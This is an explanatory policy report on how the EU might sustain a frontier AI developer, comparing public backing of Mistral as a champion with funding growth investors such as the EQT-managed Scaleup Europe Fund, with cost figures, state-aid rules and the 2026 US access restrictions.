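# Can the EU Sustain Frontier AI Developers by Funding Champions or Growth Investors?

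## What frontier developers need money for, and who they are in Europe

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in the world at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract or plan research, whereas older AI systems needed separate training for each task. A frontier developer is a company that trains these models from scratch rather than adapting or reselling them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists five that lead in computing capacity: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind is based in London, but all five are American or American-owned.

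The European Union has no company in that group, but it wants some and has begun to put public money toward that aim. Its strongest candidate is Mistral, a Paris company that raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of €21 billion. Kobie (2026) notes in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* that this valuation is still below those of its American rivals.

### What the money buys

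Frontier developers need money mostly for computing capacity, or compute, which consists chiefly of specialised chips in data centres. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use; they rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Rented compute is a running expense, like wages, so a developer cannot offer it to a bank as security the way it could a factory.

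Part of the bill is for training, in which a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model performs well on a huge body of data. The run that produces the released model is the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price such runs with a short formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

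Denain and Wu assume the training chip is an Nvidia H800, which peaks at about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. If the chips achieve 25% of that peak and rent for $2 an hour each, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. The 25% and $2 figures are guesses. Across the ranges Denain and Wu use for the main stage of training (15% to 35% of peak, $1.50 to $3 an hour), the same run costs between $12 million and $56 million.

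The final training run is still the smaller part of what a new model costs. Before it, developers pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and whole models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers over roughly the following year, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The differences between the three companies mean little because the sample is so small and the error bars are wide, but at all three, developing a model cost roughly four to ten times as much as the final runs alone. A follower, a developer that trains its own general models some months behind the frontier, can in principle skip some of the experiments by learning from others which ideas work.

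Developers also need compute for inference, which means running a model to answer customers. Each answer takes chip time, so the cost grows with use much more than it does for ordinary software. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025.

Staff is the remaining large expense. Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of three developers, in millions of dollars and as percentages of total expenses.

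| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | in the line above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

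The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings. The Anthropic figures are rougher because they come from press reports of the company's own year-end projections. All three companies spent far more than they earned and needed outside funding to cover the gap. Z.ai spent nearly twelve times what it earned. Spending has also grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is about as much as all its expenses for 2025.

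### Where the money comes from

Young technology companies mostly raise money by selling new shares to venture capital funds in a series of rounds. The first substantial one is the seed round, followed by Series A, B, C and so on. Equity raised from about Series B onward is called growth capital, or late-stage funding. A round's label shows its place in the order but is a poor guide to its size. AMI Labs, a Paris start-up then less than three months old, raised $1.03 billion in a seed round in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Pigment, a Paris company that sells business-planning software, raised only $250 million in its Series E that October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pigment raises $250M at $2.3B valuation in round led by EQT fund*.

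Venture investors rarely receive dividends. They make their return at the exit, when they sell their stake through a stock-market listing, a takeover or a sale to another investor.

Each funding round reduces the existing owners' share of the company, which is called dilution. Suppose the founders of a hypothetical company, Halden, own all 3 million of its shares. Investors agree that Halden is worth €300 million before they invest (its pre-money valuation), or €100 a share. They invest €100 million and receive 1 million new shares, so Halden is now worth €400 million (its post-money valuation). The founders still have 3 million shares, but these are now 75% of the company, and the investors own the other 25%.

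Two years later Halden needs €500 million, mostly for compute. If new investors accept a pre-money valuation of €1.5 billion, they get 500 ÷ 2,000, or 25%. The founders drop to 56.25% and the first investors to 18.75%, though the first investors' stake is now worth €375 million, up from €100 million. If the new investors value Halden at only €500 million before their investment, the same €500 million buys them half the company and leaves the founders with 37.5%. A company that must keep raising money therefore benefits greatly from a high valuation. But even at the higher valuation, Halden's first investors would have to put in another €125 million to keep their 25%, more than they paid the first time. A government that takes an early stake in a frontier developer would likewise have to invest more or let its share shrink.

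The same arithmetic applies to actual rounds. Mistral's Series C of September 2025 raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), so the investors in that round received about 14.5% of the company. AMI's backers received about 23% of AMI for their billion dollars.

Debt doesn't dilute ownership, but the borrower must repay it with interest however the business performs. Lenders therefore look for steady revenue or assets they could seize, and a young developer that rents its chips has little of either. A convertible note is a loan that can later turn into shares. Anthropic has used enough of these notes to distort its accounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a reported $80 billion "loss" to the company's rising share price, which made the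 notes more valuable and so more costly on paper.

Customers can also supply money. A customer who pays for a year of service in advance in effect gives the developer an interest-free loan. A long contract may bring in cash only as the work is done, but it gives lenders and investors future revenue to count on. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, signed a multi-year contract worth $140 million with Meta in September 2025, according to Sacra's market-research page *Black Forest Labs*.

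Finally, a company can list on a stock exchange and sell shares to the public. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai both did so in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a listing, on 26 October. A listing raises new capital and lets early investors sell their shares. The company must also publish its accounts, so outsiders know much more about the costs of MiniMax and Z.ai than about those of most of their larger rivals.

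### The developers with headquarters in the EU

Mistral is the only well-funded company in the EU that clearly trains general-purpose models from scratch. Two others have raised large sums and train their own large models, but these are of a different kind, and whether they count as general-purpose depends on how broadly the term is defined.

AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) builds world models, systems that learn to predict how a physical situation will develop and what an action will lead to. Its chairman, Yann LeCun, left Meta to start it and regards large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Mistral's products, as a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Cathay Innovation's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) lists Cathay itself, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office as co-leaders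 of the $1.03 billion round. Nvidia, Samsung, Temasek, several French industrial families and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, also invested. AMI is a bet that the frontier will move to another technology, and if LeCun is wrong about language models, the EU gains little from it in the present race.

Black Forest Labs was started in 2024 by researchers who had helped to invent the usual method of generating images. It names both Freiburg and San Francisco as headquarters. *Laying the Foundations for Visual Intelligence* (2025) announced a $300 million Series B at a post-money valuation of $3.25 billion, co-led by Salesforce Ventures and investor Anjney Midha's firm AMP. The American fund Andreessen Horowitz had led the Series A, and the company put its total funding at over $450 million (Black Forest Labs, 2025). According to Fortune (2026), its models run behind the scenes in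 a growing number of big-technology platforms and productivity apps. In July 2026 the company released FLUX 3, which it trained jointly on images, video, audio and action prediction (Black Forest Labs, 2026). FLUX 3 is broader than an image generator but still far from a model that can write software or reason through a legal question.

Paris has several smaller developers with narrower aims. H Company's models operate software on a user's behalf, Genesis AI works on robotics, Gradium works on speech, and Bioptimus trains models for biology. Clera, a start-up directory and not a strong source, lists total funding of $220 million for H Company, $101 million for Genesis AI, and $100 million for Gradium.

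The newest entrants come from a public competition run by SPRIND, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation. In July 2026 it chose ten teams for a €125 million challenge to build AI labs that can compete with those of the US and China. According to SPRIND (2026), each team gets up to €3 million at first. Up to six then receive €8 million more, and up to three a further €15.5 million. The agency takes no shares in return. Six of the ten teams are in the EU, with three in Germany, two in France and one in Italy. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) names eight of the ten, including Aionic Labs, UMA and Weight Space Labs. The rules steered teams away from copying today's leaders by requiring each to propose at least a tenfold improvement on some essential measure, such as the data or energy a model needs.

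These are research grants, and small by the field's standards. At $1.16 to the euro, about the rate in AMI's announcement, the whole challenge is worth $145 million, less than two days of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. SPRIND seems well aware of this, and plans to help the three winners each raise up to €1 billion from public and private investors when the challenge ends in autumn 2028.

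Several of the best-known AI developers in Europe are in London, outside the EU. Google DeepMind is there, as are Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion, and Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million. SPRIND counts those two rounds and AMI's as the largest early-stage rounds Europe has seen, and only AMI is in the EU.

Other companies, such as Pigment, are in the EU or began there but do not train general models. Legora, founded in Stockholm, makes AI tools for lawyers and runs entirely on models it buys from American developers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*). In September 2026 it was in talks to raise at least $300 million at a pre-money valuation of about $8.5 billion, more than twice AMI's. In 2024, Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, once Germany's main hope for a frontier developer, stopped competing to build the largest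 models.

### The question and three answers

Can public money keep at least one EU company at or close behind the frontier, and if so, who should receive it? One answer is to back a national champion, a company that a government favours with capital, contracts or rules because it wants that company in particular to succeed. In practice this means Mistral, which in April 2026 brought a plan to Brussels proposing fast visas, a single gateway for public procurement and European computing infrastructure. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2026), in *Can Europe have its AI moment?*, liked the plan but thought it neglected capital, since European start-ups had attracted only 5.13% of the world's venture funding in 2025. People who share that worry tend to favour building growth investors, which are large funds that supply late-stage equity and choose companies for their expected return. Public money comes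 in on market terms, meaning terms a private investor would accept. The EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the investment firm EQT, led Pigment's round on this model. A third answer is to spend the money instead on putting AI to use or on models that public institutions build. Legora's chief executive, Max Junestrand, wants Europe to build applications on the models it can buy and put no effort into a frontier lab. Stanciuc observes that this would suit Legora commercially. European customers have also waited longer than American ones for the newest models, and Junestrand concedes that the delay puts them at a disadvantage.

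## The case for backing one European champion

Mistral AI, the company that would be the European champion, makes the fullest case for backing one. Its white paper, *European AI: a playbook to own it*, which it took to Brussels in April 2026, proposes 22 measures for the EU to adopt. In the foreword, chief executive Arthur Mensch writes that control of AI and its infrastructure is "not optional".

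Most of the measures would help any AI company that Europeans own and run. None names Mistral as the beneficiary or would have a government buy its shares. But as long as Mistral has no comparable rival in the EU, it would get most of the benefit from any rule that favours European models.

### What Mistral and its allies want

The demand involving the most money concerns public procurement. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If a thousandth of that went to European AI models, the developers would earn €2 billion a year. That is about three times the €655 million that the French government announced for AI in June 2026, according to Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026).

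Mistral wants public buyers in strategic sectors, such as energy, health, defence and finance, to prefer companies that have their seat in the EU, do a substantial part of their work there and are under European control. The control condition would rule out European subsidiaries of American companies. Buyers could still buy from other companies if no suitable European product existed, if the need was urgent or if their systems had to work together.

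Mistral asks governments to commit in advance to buying computing capacity from European data centres, because builders can raise private money more easily once they have a customer. It also proposes a 20% tax credit for businesses that use certified European infrastructure, or 30% if they are small or in a strategic sector. The largest training runs in the EU would have to use such infrastructure. Mistral sells computing capacity itself, under the name Mistral Compute, so the tax credit and the training requirement would bring it customers.

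To attract staff, the EU would issue AI specialists four-year work permits, valid in every member state, within 15 working days. It would also encourage member states to tax employees' share options only when the employees sell, since young companies rely on options to compete for staff with American rivals that pay more.

The plan contains several measures on capital, though Praas and colleagues thought it neglected the subject. These measures change the rules for investors but provide little money. According to Mistral AI, European insurers and pension funds hold less than 1% of their assets in AI and other advanced technology, against 5–10% in the US. It says this is partly because an insurer must in practice hold €30 to €50 of its own capital against every €100 it puts into an AI fund. Mistral wants supervisors to treat such funds more like other long-term investments. These changes would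 help growth investors at least as much as they would help Mistral.

French leaders have gone further than the white paper by naming a company. In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron presented Mistral as Europe's best asset against the US and China, with figures of 50 billion (presumably euros) over five years and a gigawatt of computing capacity before 2028, according to Qué!'s *Macron señala a Mistral IA como la baza europea* (2026). At a summit in Dublin that month, Mensch told EU leaders that Europe had the technology and talent it needed but lacked speed, money and coordination, according to the Chinese news report *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局* (凤凰网, 2026). Macron called for European AI companies to have computing power, capital and customers within Europe.

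The European Commission supports only part of this. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the same summit of plans for seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres, with about €30 billion in investment. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan as stalled. Von der Leyen has also argued that Europe can gain a great deal from using AI without building the most advanced models.

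*Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*, from the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, makes the boldest version of the case. It proposes that European countries finance a 5-gigawatt data centre for Mistral by 2030, more than three times the final size of the campus that Mistral and its partners plan near Paris. The EU would require governments to choose a European provider and encourage companies to do the same. Countries other than France would get a share in the data centre to compensate them for having less choice.

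The writer reasons that Europe must work with Mistral, its one serious company, because newcomers almost never catch up with the leading American developers. But the writer concedes that Mistral is behind those developers too, and if catching up is nearly impossible, that also counts against backing Mistral. Supporting it makes sense only if there is some reason to think that public support would change its prospects, or that a company somewhat behind the frontier is still worth having.

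### Why one company, and why public money

Economies of scale provide part of the reason. A developer pays for a new model once, however many people use it, and then pays a smaller amount to serve each customer. If developing models costs F a year, serving a customer costs c and there are n customers, then

cost per customer = F ÷ n + c

Suppose building a model costs €1 billion (F) and serving each customer costs €100 (c). With 10 million customers, the total cost is €200 per customer. If five developers each built their own model and split those customers evenly, each would have 2 million customers, at a cost of €600 per customer. So if European demand is limited, one developer can serve it at a lower cost per customer than five can. American developers have the same advantage over Mistral because they already have far more customers. Champions' backers want public contracts to make up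 some of the difference.

Developers also improve with practice. Their engineers learn which experiments fail, and their customers show them where the models go wrong, so a developer that loses money early may have lower costs and better models later. This is the classic argument for protecting an infant industry, but it doesn't justify a subsidy on its own. If the company will keep the later profits, private investors have good reason to cover the early losses, as they do at Anthropic. Robert Baldwin made this objection in *The Case against Infant-Industry Tariff Protection* (1969). Defenders of subsidies have since had to show either that investors can't supply the money or that some of the benefit goes to other people.

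Some of what an AI lab learns clearly spreads to other companies, because researchers leave to join or start them. 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on an essay by Mensch, describes frontier labs as an anchor for researchers and founders, with the core training skills staying at headquarters. Mistral's history is mixed evidence for this. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, so Europe had already gained skills from labs it didn't own.

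Security of supply gives a stronger reason for public money. If the EU had a 5% chance each year of losing access to the best American models, and that loss would cost its economy €60 billion, a European substitute that prevented a third of the damage would be worth 0.05 × €60 billion × ⅓, or €1 billion a year, even in years when the EU kept its access.

Mistral's investors would receive little of the value of having a European substitute for American AI. A bank could pay Mistral to stand by as a backup, but the bank's customers would bear part of the loss from a cut-off, and each bank would be better off if others paid to keep Mistral in business. A substitute also strengthens European governments in negotiations with Washington, but no customer pays Mistral for that benefit.

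The numbers in this example are invented, and the most debatable is the last, how much damage Mistral could prevent. That depends on how much better its models are than the alternatives Europeans could still use. These might include older American models or Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. According to 虎嗅网, one Mistral customer recently switched to Chinese open-weight models on European servers and halved its costs.

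Mensch answers that users of open models can keep the current version but have no say over the next one or its licence. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote in October (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral-Chef*). This is a good argument for keeping the ability to train models in Europe, but a weaker one for using Mistral's models today.

Economists judge support for an infant industry by two conditions, named after John Stuart Mill and Charles Bastable. Mill's condition is that the company must eventually survive without help. Bastable's is that the later gains must exceed the cost of the help, with both discounted to present value.

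Suppose the EU gives a champion €1 billion a year for five years, and from the sixth year on the company needs no support and brings Europe €500 million a year in additional benefits. At a discount rate of 5%, the support costs €4.3 billion in today's money and the benefits are worth €7.8 billion. If the company needs ten years of support, the cost rises to €7.7 billion and the benefits fall to €6.1 billion because they start later. The champion then fails Bastable's condition. This condition is hard to meet in frontier AI because the cost of keeping up may keep rising, in which case the company might need more support each year.

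The security argument does not depend on Mill's condition. Governments pay for armies and emergency oil stocks every year without expecting either to become profitable. A government could fund Mistral on the same basis, but it should then admit that the payments are permanent and compare them each year with the security they provide.

### The access restrictions of 2026

Until 2026, a cut-off was mostly hypothetical. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic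 shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that such selective distribution creates a bottleneck and could affect European technology sovereignty. In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards for general use, three days before the US government restricted access to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an export control directive of 12 June ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass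 Fable's safeguards, and thought the finding too minor to justify a recall. Techzine explains that the company had no practical way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The suspension lasted 18 days, by 虎嗅网's count. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited longer for access to Mythos. Anthropic had invited the agency to use the model, but on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the agency still had no effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the agency had access.

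Backers of a European champion took the cut-off as proof that the danger was real. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called it a further illustration of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. Four days after the order, France announced new AI tools for its civil servants, barring them from using systems such as ChatGPT and requiring a French model instead (Imperatrice, 2026, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*). At the VivaTech fair that week, Macron urged people to "prefer European tech" (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*).

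The events show that Washington can remove a leading model from European businesses within hours. As Fortune (2026) points out, the US had restricted sensitive technologies before, but not one that hundreds of thousands of businesses used in their daily operations. The events are weaker evidence of a threat aimed at Europe, because the order covered all foreigners and in practice American customers lost the models too. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so European businesses mostly fell back on a slightly worse American model. Mistral would have been useful in June only where its models were better than Anthropic's older ones. It would matter far more in a wider or longer cut-off.

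The limited release of Mythos Preview was also Anthropic's own decision. A European developer with a similarly dangerous model might well restrict it too, though it would probably give European agencies access first.

Europe could instead try to secure access to American models. The Decoder found European researchers divided over whether to make large joint investments in European AI or seek access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the directive whatever it had promised its customers. The promise would have to come from the US government. G7 leaders discussed something close to this a few days later, a "trusted partners" arrangement for friendly countries, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Such an arrangement would cost much less than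 funding a frontier developer, but it would last only as long as Washington kept to it. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), arguing that tying European industry to American labs would deepen Europe's dependence on them.

### What EU law allows

EU treaty law generally forbids governments from granting state aid, which is public money that gives selected companies an advantage, distorts competition and affects trade between member states. A government that wants to grant aid must usually notify the European Commission and wait for its approval. If it pays without approval and the Commission then finds the aid unjustified, the company must return the money with interest.

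An investment on market terms is not aid. Under its market investor test, the Commission asks whether a private investor would have put in the money on the same terms. The best evidence is that private investors did so at the same time and in significant amounts. In the earlier example, private funds bought shares in the fictional Halden at €100 each. A government that bought alongside them at that price would pass the test. If it paid €150 for the same shares, a third of its payment would be aid.

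Under this test, a government must judge an investment as an investor who cares only about profit would, without counting secure supply or any other public benefit as part of its return. It may invest in Mistral if private funds would too, but the main argument for a champion is based on benefits that private funds ignore. An investment justified only by those benefits is aid and needs another legal route.

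One such route is an Important Project of Common European Interest, or IPCEI. Several member states, normally at least four, fund a joint project that markets alone would not finance. The project must go beyond the existing state of the art and benefit more of the EU than the companies and countries taking part. Companies pay part of the cost, and the aid may only fill the funding gap. If a project costs €1 billion in today's money and should earn €700 million, governments can contribute at most €300 million. In December 2023 the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion in aid from seven member states for a cloud-computing IPCEI with 19 companies as direct participants.

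An IPCEI could plausibly support Mistral's research on a new kind of model, but it couldn't pay for the computing capacity Mistral needs to serve ordinary customers, because the rules exclude normal commercial production. The process is also too slow for a field that changes every few months, since governments have to agree on a project and then get it approved.

The EU has more freedom to back a champion from its own budget. Money that the Commission awards directly is not state aid, because no national government controls it. António Costa, president of the European Council, expects the proposed European Competitiveness Fund to play a decisive role in AI investment, according to Xinhua. But such funds usually choose recipients through open competitions, so Mistral would have to win one to get the money.

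A public authority that buys something it needs at a market price gives the seller no state aid. But EU procurement law requires equal treatment of bidders, and the EU and US have promised each other access to many public contracts under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement. Mistral's preference scheme would therefore need new legislation, and perhaps changes to the EU's trade commitments. The WTO agreement has exceptions for defence and essential security, so a preference for European models would be much easier to justify in military systems than in hospital software. Mistral suggests putting a separate preference for computing infrastructure into the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act.

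### Bad choices, weak competition and American chips

Many economists distrust champions because governments tend to choose them badly. Officials know less about a technology than professional investors do, and companies that fear foreign competition have a strong incentive to lobby. Once a government has publicly tied its reputation to one company, it also finds it hard to stop funding it. Supporters of champions usually cite Airbus, and critics usually cite Northvolt, the bankrupt Swedish battery maker.

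The economic evidence has become more favorable to industrial policy in recent years. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), by Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, reviews it. Many older studies found that industries with more government support did worse. But governments often support industries because those industries are already in trouble, so the pattern is weak evidence about the effect of the support. Newer studies look for cases where industries received support or protection for reasons unrelated to their performance.

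In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) compared parts of France where the Napoleonic Wars kept out British cotton yarn with parts where it still got through. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning mills, and they kept their lead after the wars ended. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane studied South Korea's drive to build heavy and chemical industries from 1973 to 1979. The industries the government chose grew faster than other manufacturing, and the gains outlasted the programme.

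These results make it hard to claim that industrial policy always fails, but they are weaker evidence for backing Mistral. France and South Korea were adopting technologies that already existed elsewhere and changed much more slowly than AI does. In both cases whole industries received the protection or support, so the outcome didn't depend on a single company. Rodrik has long argued that governments don't need to pick winners if they can let losers go. A government with only one champion would have to abandon the policy to follow that advice, while a government with ten companies in a programme could drop the losers and keep supporting the rest.

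In *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), Philippe Aghion and co-authors studied medium-sized and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. They found that subsidies did more for productivity in industries with stronger competition, and when governments spread them across more companies. A company with rivals has to use a subsidy to improve or it will lose customers. This favours supporting several European developers rather than one, at least while they are small enough for that to be affordable.

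Backers of a champion can reply that Mistral already faces fierce competition from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even if it has no such rivals in the EU. That holds for some of their demands, such as cheaper compute, which would help Mistral compete while leaving its customers free to go elsewhere. But a procurement preference would protect it from those rivals in the public sector, and the newsletter's plan to make Mistral dominant in Europe would weaken competitive pressure further. Aghion and co-authors studied Chinese manufacturing, so their estimates may not carry over to AI, but the reasoning applies to any company with captive customers.

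Even a successful champion would give Europeans only limited control. Cornelißen observes that a company in Cologne depends on its supplier whether the model comes from Paris or San Francisco. Mistral introduced its Large 4 model on 6 October and promised to publish the parameters by the end of the month. Twenty days later, users had neither the parameters nor the licence terms. Cornelißen advises companies to prepare to switch models, whoever supplies them. One clear advantage of a Paris supplier is that it is subject to European law. That would have mattered in June, since the order came from a government.

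Mistral's dependence on American chips is a more serious limit. Mistral writes that most advanced AI training and use relies on cloud and hardware companies headquartered outside the EU. A US government that can switch off a model can also stop sales of Nvidia's chips, and no European company makes a comparable replacement. But a ban on chip sales would affect customers more slowly. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the day the order arrived, whereas the chips already in European data centres would keep running, and so would Mistral's models. Mistral would fall further behind with each generation of hardware it missed, but its customers would have time to find an alternative.

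## The case for building European growth investors

When a government puts money into a growth fund, it decides how much to invest and in what sort of company, and a professional manager picks the companies. The government doesn't have to decide whether Mistral is the right one to back.

The main argument for building growth investors is that nobody knows which European developer has the best chance. A fund can own shares in Mistral, AMI Labs and Black Forest Labs, which have bet on different kinds of model. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of reaching the frontier, backing one would give the EU a 10% chance of having a frontier developer, while backing all five would give it a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵).

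This calculation assumes that each company gets enough money to have a 10% chance of success. That is plausible if success depends mostly on having the right idea. If it depends mostly on compute, splitting the budget among five companies could leave them all too far behind to compete, and funding a single champion would be the better choice.

Fund managers also have stronger reasons than officials to choose well. They usually earn a share of the profits, and EQT, the Swedish manager of the Scaleup Europe Fund, has promised to invest a significant amount of its own capital. They can also give up on a company more easily, by staying out of the next funding round. European Business Magazine's *EQT's New Mission* calls the choice of a commercial manager the most significant decision in the fund's design, because people would have predicted that a government-run fund would decide slowly, follow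 political priorities and earn poor returns.

Europe also lacks funds that can lead large rounds. The lead investor examines the company, negotiates the price and usually supplies a large part of the money. Other investors then join on the same terms. Because many growth investments fail, a fund rarely puts much more than a tenth of its money into one company. So if the lead investor in a €400 million round has to supply €150 million, it needs a fund of about €1.5 billion. Few European funds are that large. Investors put about €15 billion a year into late-stage companies in Europe and €85 billion in the US, according to *European Tech Champions Initiative* (2026), a flyer from the European Investment Fund.

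Companies that can't find a European lead investor tend to look for an American one. Science|Business describes this as the usual pattern for European companies once they need close to €100 million, and says many move to the US at that stage. An American lead may also want American directors on the board and, later, a sale or listing in the US. European Business Magazine cites Skype, which Microsoft bought, and Spotify, which listed in the US, though it accepts both made commercial sense for the founders. A larger European fund might not have changed either outcome, since it can replace American investors but not American buyers or stock exchanges.

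### How the Scaleup Europe Fund works

The Scaleup Europe Fund is the EU's most direct attempt to create a growth investor of this size. Von der Leyen announced it in 2025, and it belongs to the EIC Fund, the investment arm of the EU's main innovation agency, the European Innovation Council (EIC). The EIC Fund already bought shares in young companies, but never for more than €30 million at a time. In an example from EIC guidance, a company needs €100 million. The EIC Fund and an investor who has already committed supply €40 million and help the company find others for the remaining €60 million. This support is useful, but a company raising several hundred million euros would still need another investor to lead the round.

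The new fund has a target size of about €5 billion. According to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*, the Commission has committed €1 billion from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and invests on the same terms as the other investors. Unlike some public investors, it does not take the first losses or cap its own profits to attract private money.

The other founding investors include two large Danish ones, Novo Holdings and the state's Export and Investment Fund (EIFO), and the Dutch pension fund ABP, which invests through its asset manager, APG. The rest are the German insurer Allianz, Sweden's Wallenberg Investments, the Spanish groups CriteriaCaixa and Santander, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo with two Italian foundations. None is French, as ActuIA's *EQT appointed manager of the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund* points out, although France is home to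 the EU's leading AI developer.

The EIC Fund's board chose EQT as manager on 18 May 2026 over the other finalist, the venture firm Atomico. The parties then completed the legal work, and the European Commission (2026) announced on 4 August that the fund was operating.

EQT decides which companies get money. The Commission and the other investors have seats in the fund's governing bodies but do not direct individual investments. An investment committee chaired by Christian Sinding of EQT makes the final decision. In June, Sinding said that EQT was considering more than 1,000 companies and had been in contact with 126 (Zamfir, 2026, *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene*). It planned to invest in 30 to 35. Sinding also wanted the fund to move as quickly as American investors.

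Each investment is between €30 million and €300 million, according to EQT's *Scaleup Europe Fund*, and a successful company can receive €500 million or more over several rounds. The EIC's figure of €100 million or more includes later investments in the same company. The fund buys shares from Series B until just before a stock-market listing. More than half of the companies will be early investments, and EQT will keep investing in those that do well. The rest will be larger companies that should produce returns sooner.

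To qualify for the fund, a company must be in the EU or an associated country, or intend to move there, and must develop technology in one of the fund's strategic fields, which include AI, semiconductors, energy and biotechnology. The EIC's work programme, as quoted by Science|Business, requires companies to "retain the majority of their value creation", including their intellectual property, in the EU or associated countries. The fund will also prefer European exits, such as a listing in Europe or a sale to a European buyer. How this works in practice depends on its investment guidelines and the terms of each deal.

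The fund planned to hold a second fundraising round after the founders signed. The EIC said that non-European investors might join if they shared the fund's aims and the investor base stayed firmly European. Temasek, the Singaporean state investment company that also backed AMI Labs, has since joined.

### The first investment

On 5 August, the day after the fund began operating, EQT announced an investment in ICEYE, a Finnish company whose radar satellites can observe the ground at night and through cloud. ICEYE supplies satellite systems to seven European governments. According to EQT (2026), the fund co-led a €1 billion financing round that valued ICEYE at more than €10 billion. Only €450 million of the round was new capital for the company. The rest, Paperjam explains, went to earlier shareholders for their existing shares.

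EQT did not disclose how much the fund invested. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Europe's $6B Tech Fund Just Made Its First Big Investment*, puts the amount at €300 million. That would be two-thirds of the new capital in a round that had another lead investor and at least eight other participants. Either the figure is too high or the fund bought existing shares as well.

The deal is weak evidence that European companies lack a lead investor at home. ICEYE had announced the round in June, before the fund legally existed. Chomsky, in *ICEYE raises over €1 billion in Series F funding*, names the American firm General Atlantic as the lead, followed by several Finnish investors and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. By August, Tech.eu's *Scaleup Europe Fund makes first investment, co-leading Iceye's €1BN round* (2026) described General Atlantic and the European fund as co-leads. EQT may well have been part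 of the talks from the start, but ICEYE had no trouble attracting money.

It was also expensive, because ICEYE's valuation had risen from €2.4 billion to more than €10 billion in half a year, according to Staunstrup (2026), in *EQT:s nya jättefond gör debut, satsar på finskt spionsatellitbolag*. But the fund gave the company, whose customers include defence ministries and intelligence services, a European lead investor alongside the American one. The fund has since led Pigment's round, and took part in Mistral's in September.

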